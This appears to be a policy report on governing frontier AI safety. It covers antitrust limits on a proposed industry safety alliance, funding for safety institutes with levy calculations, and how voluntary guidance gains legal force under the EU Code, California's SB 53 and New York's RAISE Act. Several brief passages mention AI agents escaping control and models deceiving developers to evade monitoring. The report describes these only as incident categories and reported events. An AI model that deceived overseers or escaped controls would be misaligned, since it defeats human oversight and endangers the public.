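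Congress has since given standards bodies some protection. Under a 2004 law, courts must weigh the benefits of their standards work against the harm. A body that notifies the authorities in time also has to pay only a successful plaintiff's actual losses, instead of the usual triple. On the $3.3 million in losses that a jury first found in Hydrolevel's case, that would save $6.6 million. But the law mainly protects the body, not the companies that take part, and it doesn't cover agreements on prices or dividing up a market. Holland & Knight likewise describes the existing protections as only partial.

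FINRA has stronger protection from competition law than SAFA would, because a government agency, the SEC, supervises it. In 1975 the Supreme Court ruled that competition law did not apply to the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions, because Congress had put the SEC in charge of supervising them. SAFA would copy FINRA but lack the government supervision that makes this protection possible.

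### Do the companies need an exemption?

Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering "certain kinds of safety conversations". Some senators had already tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). In early October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown. But OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that the three companies did not need a waiver just to talk about safety.

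The Justice Department holds that existing law leaves room for safety work. In April its acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, said the department was monitoring collaboration between AI companies but open to "creative solutions", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Stanley Woodward, who has since taken charge of the antitrust division, suggested that the current rules could accommodate coordination on safety. He said any frontier company with a concern "would get a meeting". The department was reportedly considering new guidance, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

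Woodward alluded to a 2014 statement in which the department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reassured companies that they could usually share technical information about cyberattacks. The statement helps with jailbreaks and incident reports, but not with agreements about release dates or the pace of development. Companies also lack general guidance on collaboration between competitors. The two agencies withdrew their guidelines in December 2024 and asked for views on a replacement in February 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

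The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was more hostile. He said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time, because the combination could protect them from new competitors. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he was giving his personal opinion. Two of President Biden's competition officials, Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, also thought existing law was adequate. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse".

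SAFA's founders could also reduce the uncertainty by describing their plans for common tests, incident reports and auditors' qualifications to the Justice Department, which would reply with a letter saying whether it currently intends to challenge them. The letter would not stop private plaintiffs, such as the four subscribers, from suing, but the founders would have to put their plans in writing to get it. The department publishes these letters, so competitors and consumer groups could read them.

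An agreement to slow down needs more than a letter. If safety requires a slowdown, Congress could order one or authorise a regulator to do so. The companies would then obey a public rule that also applied to competitors that had not attended the meetings.

### Would SAFA count as a consensus body?

The White House budget office's Circular A-119 sets out five criteria for voluntary consensus bodies. Federal agencies should generally use these bodies' standards instead of writing their own where practical. The 2004 law on standards bodies relies on the same criteria, so meeting them would give SAFA legal protection and make its standards easier for the government to adopt. The table compares Hassabis's proposal and SAFA with the criteria, using public information as of early December.

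| Criterion | What it requires | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Interested parties can take part on fair terms | Partly met: any developer with a qualifying model can join, but others' role in drafting is unclear | Unmet so far: three companies lead the planning, and membership is undecided |
| Balance | No single interest dominates | Met on paper, if the board has an independent majority | Unmet so far: three developers control the plan, and the board is unknown |
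| Due process | Published procedures, notice of meetings, time to comment, and a fair way to resolve disputes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Appeal | An impartial hearing for complaints about procedure | Unknown | Unknown |
| Consensus | General agreement, after fair consideration of objections | Unknown | Unknown |

SAFA's founders may still be writing its rules and could meet most of the criteria if they wanted to, so it would be unfair to call SAFA a failure on this basis. Appeals would be especially important, since a developer that failed a test could lose a release worth billions of dollars. If the review takes place within 30 days of release, the appeal would also have to be quick, perhaps a few days in front of experts with no connection to the developer or its competitors.

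SAFA could keep its test questions secret and still be open about its standards, much as examination boards publish the syllabus and marking rules but withhold the questions until the day of the exam. It could invite public comment on which abilities to test, how to score them and what counts as a pass, while allowing only a few independent specialists to see the questions. An outside reviewer would have to confirm that the questions matched the published rules.

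The companies could also use an existing open process. In June 2026, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited people from industry, government, universities and civil society to help write a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI. The work is taking place at INCITS, an ANSI-accredited US committee on information technology standards. SAFA could keep the fast-changing tests and pass the settled parts to INCITS, where Cohere, open-weight developers and consumer groups could argue for changes without an invitation from their competitors.

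## Who should pay for the guidance and the science behind it?

Companies will probably pay for most of the drafting of guidance, because drafting costs little and they benefit from the guidance. They have weaker reasons to fund research on how to measure danger, or to pay outsiders to test and audit their models. Governments can fund that work from taxes or make the companies pay for it, but every arrangement gives somebody the power to withdraw the money.

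### Which costs would companies cover by themselves?

Drafting guidance and convening contributors cost little more than salaries, meetings and travel. A developer that helps write a guide gets a text it can follow and some protection against careless competitors. It has less reason to pay for critics to attend, or for an editor to keep the text up to date for years. If governments left drafting to the companies, the companies would probably produce plenty of guidance but involve too few outsiders.

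Research on measurement is a harder case, because anyone can use a published test without paying for its development. Suppose a new biological test costs $1 million to develop and is worth $300,000 to each of six developers (these numbers are invented). Its total value to them is $1.8 million, so the test is worth developing. But no developer would pay for it alone, and each would prefer the other five to pay. A company also has little commercial reason to fund research that might show that its own product is dangerous.

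Developers will always test their models to some extent, since they need to know whether a product works. They are more likely to economise on slow, expensive tests of harm to third parties, such as trials with human participants, which none of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index had run on its flagship model. Outside testers could fill the gap, but they need computing power and staff who could earn more at a developer. Elon Musk has proposed that competing developers test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). That would spread the cost, but each company would get an early look at its competitors' products and might test them leniently in the hope of the same treatment.

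A company will pay for an audit if a customer, an insurer or a law requires one, but it then has a reason to choose a cheap and lenient auditor. Anthropic's draft bill for Congress raises a similar worry because it could let developers pay the salaries of the evaluators who judge their models, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*.

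### How much money do the existing bodies have?

The figures below for the Forum and the AI Safety Fund, which gives grants to outside researchers, come from the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report*. The figures for UK AISI come from DSIT (2025), the British science department. CAISI's current budget comes from the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), from members of Congress, and the request for the next year comes from *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The last row covers a UK AISI programme for research on making AI systems behave as intended, described in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026).

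| Body or programme | Period | Money | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Fiscal year 2024 | $2 million | Member companies |
| Frontier Model Forum | Fiscal year 2025 | $3 million | Member companies |
| AI Safety Fund | Total since late 2023 | $12 million | Four companies and several philanthropists |
| UK AISI | 2025/26 | £66 million | UK government |
| UK AISI | Each year from 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60 million, as planned in October 2025 | UK government |
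| CAISI | Fiscal year 2026 | $10 million | US government |
| CAISI | Fiscal year 2027 | $28 million requested | US government |
| Alignment Project, first round | March 2026 | £27 million | Governments and companies |

The Forum reports its spending only as percentages. It spent between 55% and 61% on programmes in the two years, and most of the rest on administration. Even if the Forum spent all its revenue in fiscal year 2025, its programmes would have cost at most about $1.8 million. These figures probably leave out the time that engineers at the member companies contribute.

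Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support the AI Safety Fund, together with three foundations and the investor Jaan Tallinn. By November 2025, the fund had awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in a first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in a second. One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research. Company safety teams, regulators and academics can all use the test, so one company would have little reason to fund it alone.

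The fund was more independent at the start. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* described the Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, as its independent administrator. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since then, so the companies' own association now decides which outside researchers get the money. It chose the second round of grantees from more than 100 proposals, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Less than $3 million should remain, and according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, it is reserved for narrow projects on urgent problems.

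The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has far more to spend, but its budget covers testing models and advising ministers as well as research. The October 2025 plan would have cut that budget by £6 million a year, to a level meant to maintain its current operations. A year later, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million, or about $161 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The Treasury did not say how many years the money must last, so the new annual budget is unclear.

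At the same exchange rate, the £60 million planned for UK AISI in 2026/27 is about $80 million, eight times the $10 million Congress gave CAISI for fiscal year 2026. CAISI's money was part of $55 million for AI research and measurement at NIST, its parent agency. Gates and Szakal put CAISI's budget at $11 million. The president's request for 2027 would raise CAISI's budget to $28 million but cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. NIST planned to protect its AI work from the cuts, but CAISI is small and relies on colleagues in other laboratories, so it could still lose some of their help.

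The Alignment Project's first round funded 60 research projects in eight countries. Griffin (2026) reports in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* that it received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Some of the rejected proposals were no doubt weak, but the shortage seems to be of money more than of willing researchers.

### Who can threaten to withdraw the money?

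| Funding model | Who can withdraw the money | What that does to independence |
|---|---|---|
| Member fees | Any member, by leaving | Staff have a reason to avoid rules that a member dislikes |
| Compulsory levy | The legislature, but no single company | One company has little leverage, though the industry can lobby together for a lower rate |
| Public grants to an industry-run secretariat | The agency that awards the grants, and the members if they also pay fees | Companies still control the text, and the secretariat has to please officials too |
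| Public money for a body outside industry | The legislature and ministers | Companies lose financial leverage, and politicians gain it |

Member fees matter much more to an industry body than to the companies that pay them. If the Forum's six members had contributed equally to its revenue in fiscal year 2025, each would have paid $500,000. A company with billions in revenue would hardly notice the saving if it left, but the Forum would lose a sixth of its income. Nuclear utilities and brokers also pay for their own safety and conduct bodies but can't easily leave them, whereas an AI developer that left the Forum could keep operating as before.

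A public grant to an industry-run secretariat would help with work that companies neglect, such as bringing in outsiders or maintaining old documents, but it would not change who votes on the text. If the grant became a large part of the budget, officials could press the secretariat to soften a finding that embarrassed the government, and the companies might have no reason to object.

CAISI's recent history shows the risks of relying on the government alone. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that the centre could benefit from more resources, FedScoop reported. In April the Commerce Department fired a new director within days, and his replacement soon left too. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* reported that by November the centre still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its regular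 safety assessments. It had, however, contributed to the October guidance on test incidents.

CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported on 12 October that the administration also planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics fear that the White House could have findings altered or toned down to favour the industry. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but a testing body can evidently stop reporting publicly without losing its budget.

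UK AISI has had more stable support. A columnist in Mint's *AI oversight* argued that Britain had already built the watchdog that American AI executives say they want, because a state-backed agency has no commercial conflicts of interest. UK AISI's funding is largely free of such conflicts, but the institute also needs access to models, which companies provide voluntarily. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warned in November that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release.

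Gifts in kind can create the same dependence. The British government is putting £100 million into a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing up to £200 million in credits for their models. The credits probably cost the companies much less than their face value. But if the laboratory builds its methods around those models, the companies could influence it by threatening not to renew the credits.

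People who work for a public funder can have conflicts of interest too. Matt Clifford chairs ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, and planned to keep that position while taking a senior role at Anthropic. Dame Chi Onwurah, the MP who chaired Parliament's science committee, asked the government how it had assessed the conflict and what would stop commercially valuable information from leaking. The case suggests that a public funder needs written rules about its staff's outside jobs as much as an industry body does, though her questions are not evidence that anyone did anything wrong.

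### What would a levy raise?

A safety levy is a compulsory charge on the companies in an industry to pay for safety work. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) describes many possible taxes without recommending one. They include a tax on AI companies' revenue and a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. A safety levy could work like a very small revenue tax whose proceeds went only to testing, research and guidance.

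Suppose the rate were 0.05%, or five cents for every $100 of revenue. Anthropic filed its accounts with US regulators on 26 October 2026, before a planned sale of shares. It left its annualised revenue blank but stated that its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.56 billion, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. Multiplying by four gives an annual rate of $46.24 billion:

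0.0005 × $46.24 billion = about $23.1 million a year

That is nearly eight times the Forum's revenue in fiscal year 2025 and almost twice everything the AI Safety Fund has raised since 2023. It is also more than twice CAISI's budget for fiscal year 2026, but about 29% of the £60 million planned for UK AISI in 2026/27. Anthropic could easily afford the levy, which would be about $5.8 million a quarter, or 0.6% of its operating income of $974 million in the second quarter.

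The size of the levy depends on which revenue the law counts. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Doubling that to estimate revenue for the full year gives a levy of about $16.3 million. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* puts revenue for the whole of 2025 at $4.585 billion, which would produce a levy of only $2.3 million. In 2023, when companies were writing the first safety frameworks, Anthropic's revenue was $41 million and the levy would have raised about $20,000.

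A levy at a fixed rate therefore raises very little while an industry is young, when basic research is most needed. It would also raise less if sales collapsed after an accident, when investigators would need more money. Anthropic warns investors that its growth may not last. A legislature could avoid both problems by fixing the safety budget first and dividing the cost among developers in proportion to their revenue.

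The calculation covers only one company. Including the others would raise much more, but Google and Meta earn most of their revenue from other products, so officials would have to decide how much comes from frontier AI. They would also have to avoid charging both companies for the same sale if a customer bought access to Claude through another company's cloud service.

Revenue is a poor measure of danger as well. A developer might owe almost nothing if it gave away a powerful model or used its best model only inside the company. The sum also leaves out the cost of collecting the money, the difficulty of charging foreign developers, and the chance that companies would raise their prices. It does not include the computing power and access to models that testers need, which companies might stop providing free if they were already paying a levy.

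### Should taxpayers contribute at all?

Public funding can pay for research that no company would commission, such as a study of whether the industry's favourite safeguards work. It can also help small developers take part. A start-up with 30 employees can't easily spare an engineer for a year of meetings, but a grant could cover that engineer's time. The government could make free public access to the finished guidance and test software a condition of the grant.

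Public funding for UK AISI isn't a subsidy to AI companies, because the public benefits when someone other than the developer finds a dangerous fault. The obvious objection is that the companies are rich. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, more than 1,600 times UK AISI's planned budget for 2026/27. Companies also like public testing. techUK, which represents British technology companies, had asked the government to give UK AISI more money, according to its *Budget Bytes*. It would be much harder to justify using taxes to pay for meetings that the companies would have held anyway.

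One reply is matched funding, in which the government adds, for example, £1 for every £1 from industry. The companies then pay half, but each gains leverage, because withdrawing £1 costs the body £2. Requiring companies to pay several years' contributions in advance would reduce that problem, as would having many contributors. OpenAI has committed about £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, equal to roughly a fifth of the first round. Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic have also contributed, so no single company's departure would end the programme.

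Another objection is that public money makes an industry's rules look official. A company might tell customers that it follows "government-funded" guidance even if no official had judged whether the guidance was strict enough. Published terms would help if they stated that the grant isn't an endorsement and specified who chooses the research topics and who sees drafts early. They should also give researchers the right to publish without asking the funder, whether the funder is a company or a government.

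The hardest objection to answer is that a new government can end the funding. Multi-year grants help, but they offer less protection than they seem to. DSIT, for example, planned UK AISI's budget four years ahead but described its figures as a guide and kept the power to move money between programmes.

In the United States, supporters of CAISI want to protect it by law. In June, a House committee advanced a bill to do that, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). On 24 November, Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported that Republicans still hoped to pass House legislation before the new Congress met on 3 January 2027. The bill would authorise $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029, about ten times its current budget. Even if it passes, Congress normally has to approve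 the spending each year, so a later majority could keep the centre in law but give it almost no money.

A levy that went straight to the safety body would be harder to cut quietly, since legislators would have to change the law to stop it. The same protection would make a bad safety body harder to close. Legislators could give the levy an end date, perhaps after five years, and require an independent review of the body's work before voting on whether to renew the levy.

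## How does voluntary guidance acquire legal force?

Voluntary guidance acquires legal force when a regulator or court attaches consequences to following or ignoring it. This can happen in at least four ways:

- a regulator accepts the guidance as a way to comply with a law;
- a disclosure law requires companies to explain how they use the guidance, and then to do what they said;
- a court uses the guidance to judge whether a company took reasonable care;
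- a regulator treats a company's promise to follow the guidance as a claim that must be true.

All four can already affect frontier AI companies, although liability and deception law are still largely untested there.

### Compliance: the EU Code of Practice

The EU AI Act often states the obligations of general-purpose model providers only in general terms. Article 55, for example, requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Code of Practice describes how to do so.

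Thirteen independent experts drew up the Code (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025), and companies, academics and campaign groups commented on successive drafts. The Code came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months late (Jackson, *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook*, 2025). Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter sets out what the Commission calls state-of-the-art practices, so methods that began inside companies now help to define compliance with EU law.

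The Code's legal effect comes from the Act, which lets providers rely on an approved code to show compliance until a European standard replaces it. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

The European Commission concentrates on checking that providers that sign the Code follow it. Its *General FAQ* says that a provider that doesn't sign must report its own measures and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. Even a company that rejects the Code may therefore end up measuring itself against it. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models.

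By September 2026, 21 providers had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. It is the only member of the Frontier Model Forum that has not signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter. According to Outlook Business (2025), it considered the rules on transparency and copyright harmful. It must show in some other way that it meets its duties in those two areas. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are not listed as signatories.

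The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue would be about $138 million. For models already on the market in August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

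The Act requires the Commission to consider a provider's commitments under the Code when setting a fine. This is consistent with *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025), which reported that signatories were expected to receive smaller fines. For the first year, the Commission promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. A broken commitment could now lead to an investigation.

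A signatory may withdraw at any time, and an updated Code will bind only those that sign the new version. But withdrawing doesn't release a company from the Act. The Code is voluntary only in that a company can choose how to prove that it complies with the Act.

### Disclosure: California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, turned publishing a safety framework from a voluntary practice into a legal requirement for large frontier developers. In the law's opening findings, the legislature called the practice "an industry best practice" but made it compulsory because it judged that some developers' reporting was inconsistent or insufficient (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Large frontier developers are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

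The key text is California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. It requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including how it incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices".

This does not require developers to adopt any particular standard. A developer could explain that it had read the Forum's reports and preferred another method. But once a method is in the framework, the developer has to use it. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, the state attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't.

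Under SB 53, the company can still change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The law would therefore not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, though it makes such changes harder to hide.

New York copied much of this when it amended its RAISE Act in March 2026. The table compares the two laws, based on the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

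| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Framework | Describe the approach to ten subjects | Describe "in detail" how the company handles the same ten |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after establishing it, or having good reason to believe it happened |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Tell a suitable authority within 24 hours | The same |
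| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million at first, then $3 million per violation |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |

The most important difference between New York and California may be that New York's office can write further rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that California did not give its agency a similarly broad power. If companies' descriptions of their tests proved useless, New York's office could require more information without a new statute. Large developers will also share the cost of running the office, so New York has already created a small levy.

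Both laws define a critical safety incident narrowly. It has to fall into one of four categories:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, which leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, which leads to death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

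A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The breach of Hugging Face injured nobody and apparently caused far less than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI would probably have had to report it under these definitions only if its agents had deceived the company in the way the last category describes. California's legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that caused harm, according to a State Assembly analysis. As a result, the laws exclude many near-misses.

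Incident reports also go to the state, which keeps them out of public records. Neither law gives the company a general duty to tell the victim. California will publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027, and New York from 2028.

Guidance can also become binding through the reporting rules. Either state can designate a federal guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as its own. A developer may then choose to follow the federal document instead, and would break state law if it failed to meet that document's standards. The incident practices that NIST and two other agencies published in October would probably not qualify as written, because they only encourage companies to report.

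The federal government could override both laws. President Trump has ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers both of these laws prime targets.

### Liability: what counts as reasonable care?

In US negligence law, someone who sues a company generally has to show that it failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. When judging whether a company took reasonable care, courts often look at industry practice. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary standards such as NIST's AI risk framework may therefore carry legal weight even though no statute requires companies to follow them.

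Following industry custom doesn't always protect a company from liability. In a 1932 case, tugboats lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, and few tug owners supplied radios at the time. The court still held the owner responsible, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a useful precaution.

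Under the rule Hand gave in 1947, a company is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose a test costs $2 million and would remove a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model causes $5 billion of harm (these numbers are invented). The test would prevent $5 million of expected harm, so skipping it would be unreasonable even if every competitor skipped it too. Nobody knows the probability that a frontier model will cause such harm, and courts rarely do the calculation so precisely.

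Good guidance can help fill this gap. If a published guide recommends a test, the person suing can use it to show that experts had recognised the danger, that the test was available, and that the company should have known about both. The October practices, for example, advise developers to try to defeat their own controls before relying on them. A company whose agents escaped in June could argue that no such shared guidance existed, but that argument would be much harder to make for a company that skipped this step in 2027.

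A company that followed the guidance could cite this in its defence, though a court might still find the guidance too weak. Developers therefore have a reason to care whether the Forum's reports are good.

The RAISE Act doesn't let victims sue for violations of the Act itself, but it preserves their rights under other laws. If a criminal used a model to attack a hospital, the hospital could still sue the company that developed it for negligence and cite the company's published framework as evidence. Causation may be the hardest part to prove, because the hospital would have to show that a test the company hadn't run would have revealed the danger and led the company to prevent the attack.

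### Deception: when is a broken promise illegal?

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

A broken safety promise does not automatically meet this test. Anthropic announced that it was dropping its promise to pause, so it would be hard to argue that it misled customers afterwards. xAI released Grok 4 without the evaluation results it had promised, so its promise looks more like a misleading statement. But the FTC would still have to show that the promise was likely to influence customers, and few people read a developer's safety framework before choosing a chatbot. The FTC could more easily challenge an advertisement claiming that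 an AI agent never exceeds its instructions.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company violates it. For example, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 order about its privacy promises.

On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that the agency had not said whether it had found any violations. *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* (The Indian Express) cites a person familiar with the inquiry, who said it covers unfair as well as deceptive practices and will probably consider harm from AI systems that escape control. A practice can be unfair even if the company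 never promised anything, but the FTC has to show that the practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits.

By mid-October the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as some marketing material, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The agency also reportedly planned to question senior executives. The day before Engadget's report, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws. The subpoenas are the latest confirmed step in the FTC's inquiry, and it isn't known whether the agency is comparing the companies' conduct with their safety frameworks.

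Investors can also sue over misleading statements. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) describes a case against General Motors and its self-driving car company, Cruise. Executives had called the cars "fully driverless" and said they were capable of "Level 4" autonomy. In March 2025 a federal court allowed claims about "Level 4" to proceed, but not claims about "fully driverless". An industry standard defined Level 4, so the court could compare the company's statement with the definition, whereas "fully driverless" meant only that nobody was sitting at the wheel.

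An AI company that claims to follow a Forum report or an ISO standard could face the same comparison. This will matter more as developers sell shares to the public.

### How do the consequences differ for one broken promise?

Suppose a large developer promises in its published framework that outside experts will test every new model for biological risks before release, then skips the test for one model and tells nobody. The table shows what could follow if the company has signed the EU Code and the model is available in Europe and California.

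| Route | Who can act | What they must show | What the company faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | European Commission | The company failed in its duties under the AI Act, with the missed test as evidence | Orders about the model, or a fine of up to 3% of turnover |
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | The company did not follow its framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Negligence | Someone the model harmed | Skipping the test was unreasonable and caused the harm | Damages, usually with no fixed limit |
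| Deception | The FTC | The promise was likely to mislead consumers and affect their choices | Usually an order, with penalties for violating it |

The violation of SB 53 would be the easiest to prove, because nobody has to have been hurt and the company wrote the rule itself. It would also probably cost the company the least. A negligence claim could bankrupt the company, but only after a disaster.

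If the company had never published a framework, it would still break SB 53, and it would also break the Code if it had no framework to give the Commission. But someone suing for negligence would have one fewer document to rely on, and the FTC would have no promise to compare with the company's conduct. Liability and deception law can therefore give a company a reason to say less, while disclosure laws push it to say more.

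### Does legal weight make guidance vaguer?

Lawyers already advise companies to be careful with precise language. Pao and colleagues, partners at a law firm, recommend plain, nontechnical wording in public statements because courts are less likely to measure it against an official definition. They also suggest checking statements to investors for words such as "all" and "every". This advice could make a company more honest if it stops claiming that a safeguard covers every model when it covers only one. But it could also lead a company to replace "we follow the Forum's method" with "we test our models carefully", which nobody can check.

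The advice shows that the incentive exists, but not how strongly companies respond to it. No study appears to have isolated the effect of the new laws on what companies write, and the evidence is mixed. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it gave competition as its main reason. The Future of Life Institute, however, found that five leading developers published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Longer frameworks can still be vague, but these companies did not respond to the laws by publishing less.

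There is better evidence that official texts become less demanding as they approach legal force. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required companies to describe their testing "in specific detail" and to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that legislators removed both requirements. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added an exception for false statements made reasonably and in good faith. New York later cut its maximum penalties by 90%.

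The drafters of the EU Code made a similar change. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained no key performance indicators, which would have given officials specific measures to check, and strengthened the reporting commitments instead. These changes don't prove that companies demanded weaker texts, since drafters may have found some requirements impractical. Still, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) warn in *Regulating AI Agents* that providers' discretion under the EU system and industry's role in setting standards could dilute the rules for AI agents.

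Regulators can respond by setting the minimum content themselves. SB 53 does this in a basic way by requiring a framework to cover all ten subjects. But a company could cover a subject in two vague sentences and argue that it had described its "approach". New York's requirement for detail should make that harder. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) goes further and proposes that federal agencies turn industry best practices into standards, including minimum safety measures, and hold companies to them. Those standards would apply however vaguely a company wrote its own framework.

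Courts can also avoid penalizing companies for setting themselves high standards. In 2002, in a case brought by a shopper who had slipped on a wet floor at a Walmart store, Indiana's highest court ruled that the store's safety manual did not define the care the law required. It reasoned partly that companies should be able to aim higher than the law without turning their best practices into legal duties. If courts treated AI developers' safety frameworks the same way, a developer could promise extra tests without making every missed test proof of negligence.

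SB 53 is stricter because a developer must comply with everything in its framework, including promises that go beyond the legal minimum. A regulator could reduce this problem by asking companies to separate firm commitments from goals and requiring them to disclose the facts readers need to compare test results. New York's office could probably require these disclosures through its rule-making power, but it would also need a way to verify them.

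## Who should check compliance, and what should government oversee?

Whoever verifies a developer's safety claims needs access to its systems and should have no stake in the result. Company staff have access but also have a stake, and officials often lack both access and technical skill. Most recent proposals therefore assign the job to external auditors, and the dispute is over how closely government should supervise those auditors.

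### How far can government involvement go?

The table lists six roles that a government can take, from the lightest to the strongest.

| Role | What officials do | Arrangements in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | Receive information | California's emergency services office, under SB 53 |
| Convener | Bring companies together to make promises | The White House accord |
| Tester | Examine models themselves | CAISI and UK AISI, with the companies' consent |
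| Approver of auditors | Decide who is qualified to check a company | Two California laws that state agencies are putting into effect |
| Approver of rules | Decide whether an industry text is good enough | The European Commission, for the EU Code of Practice |
| Enforcer | Punish a company or stop a model | California's attorney general, the European Commission, and the US Commerce Department through export controls |

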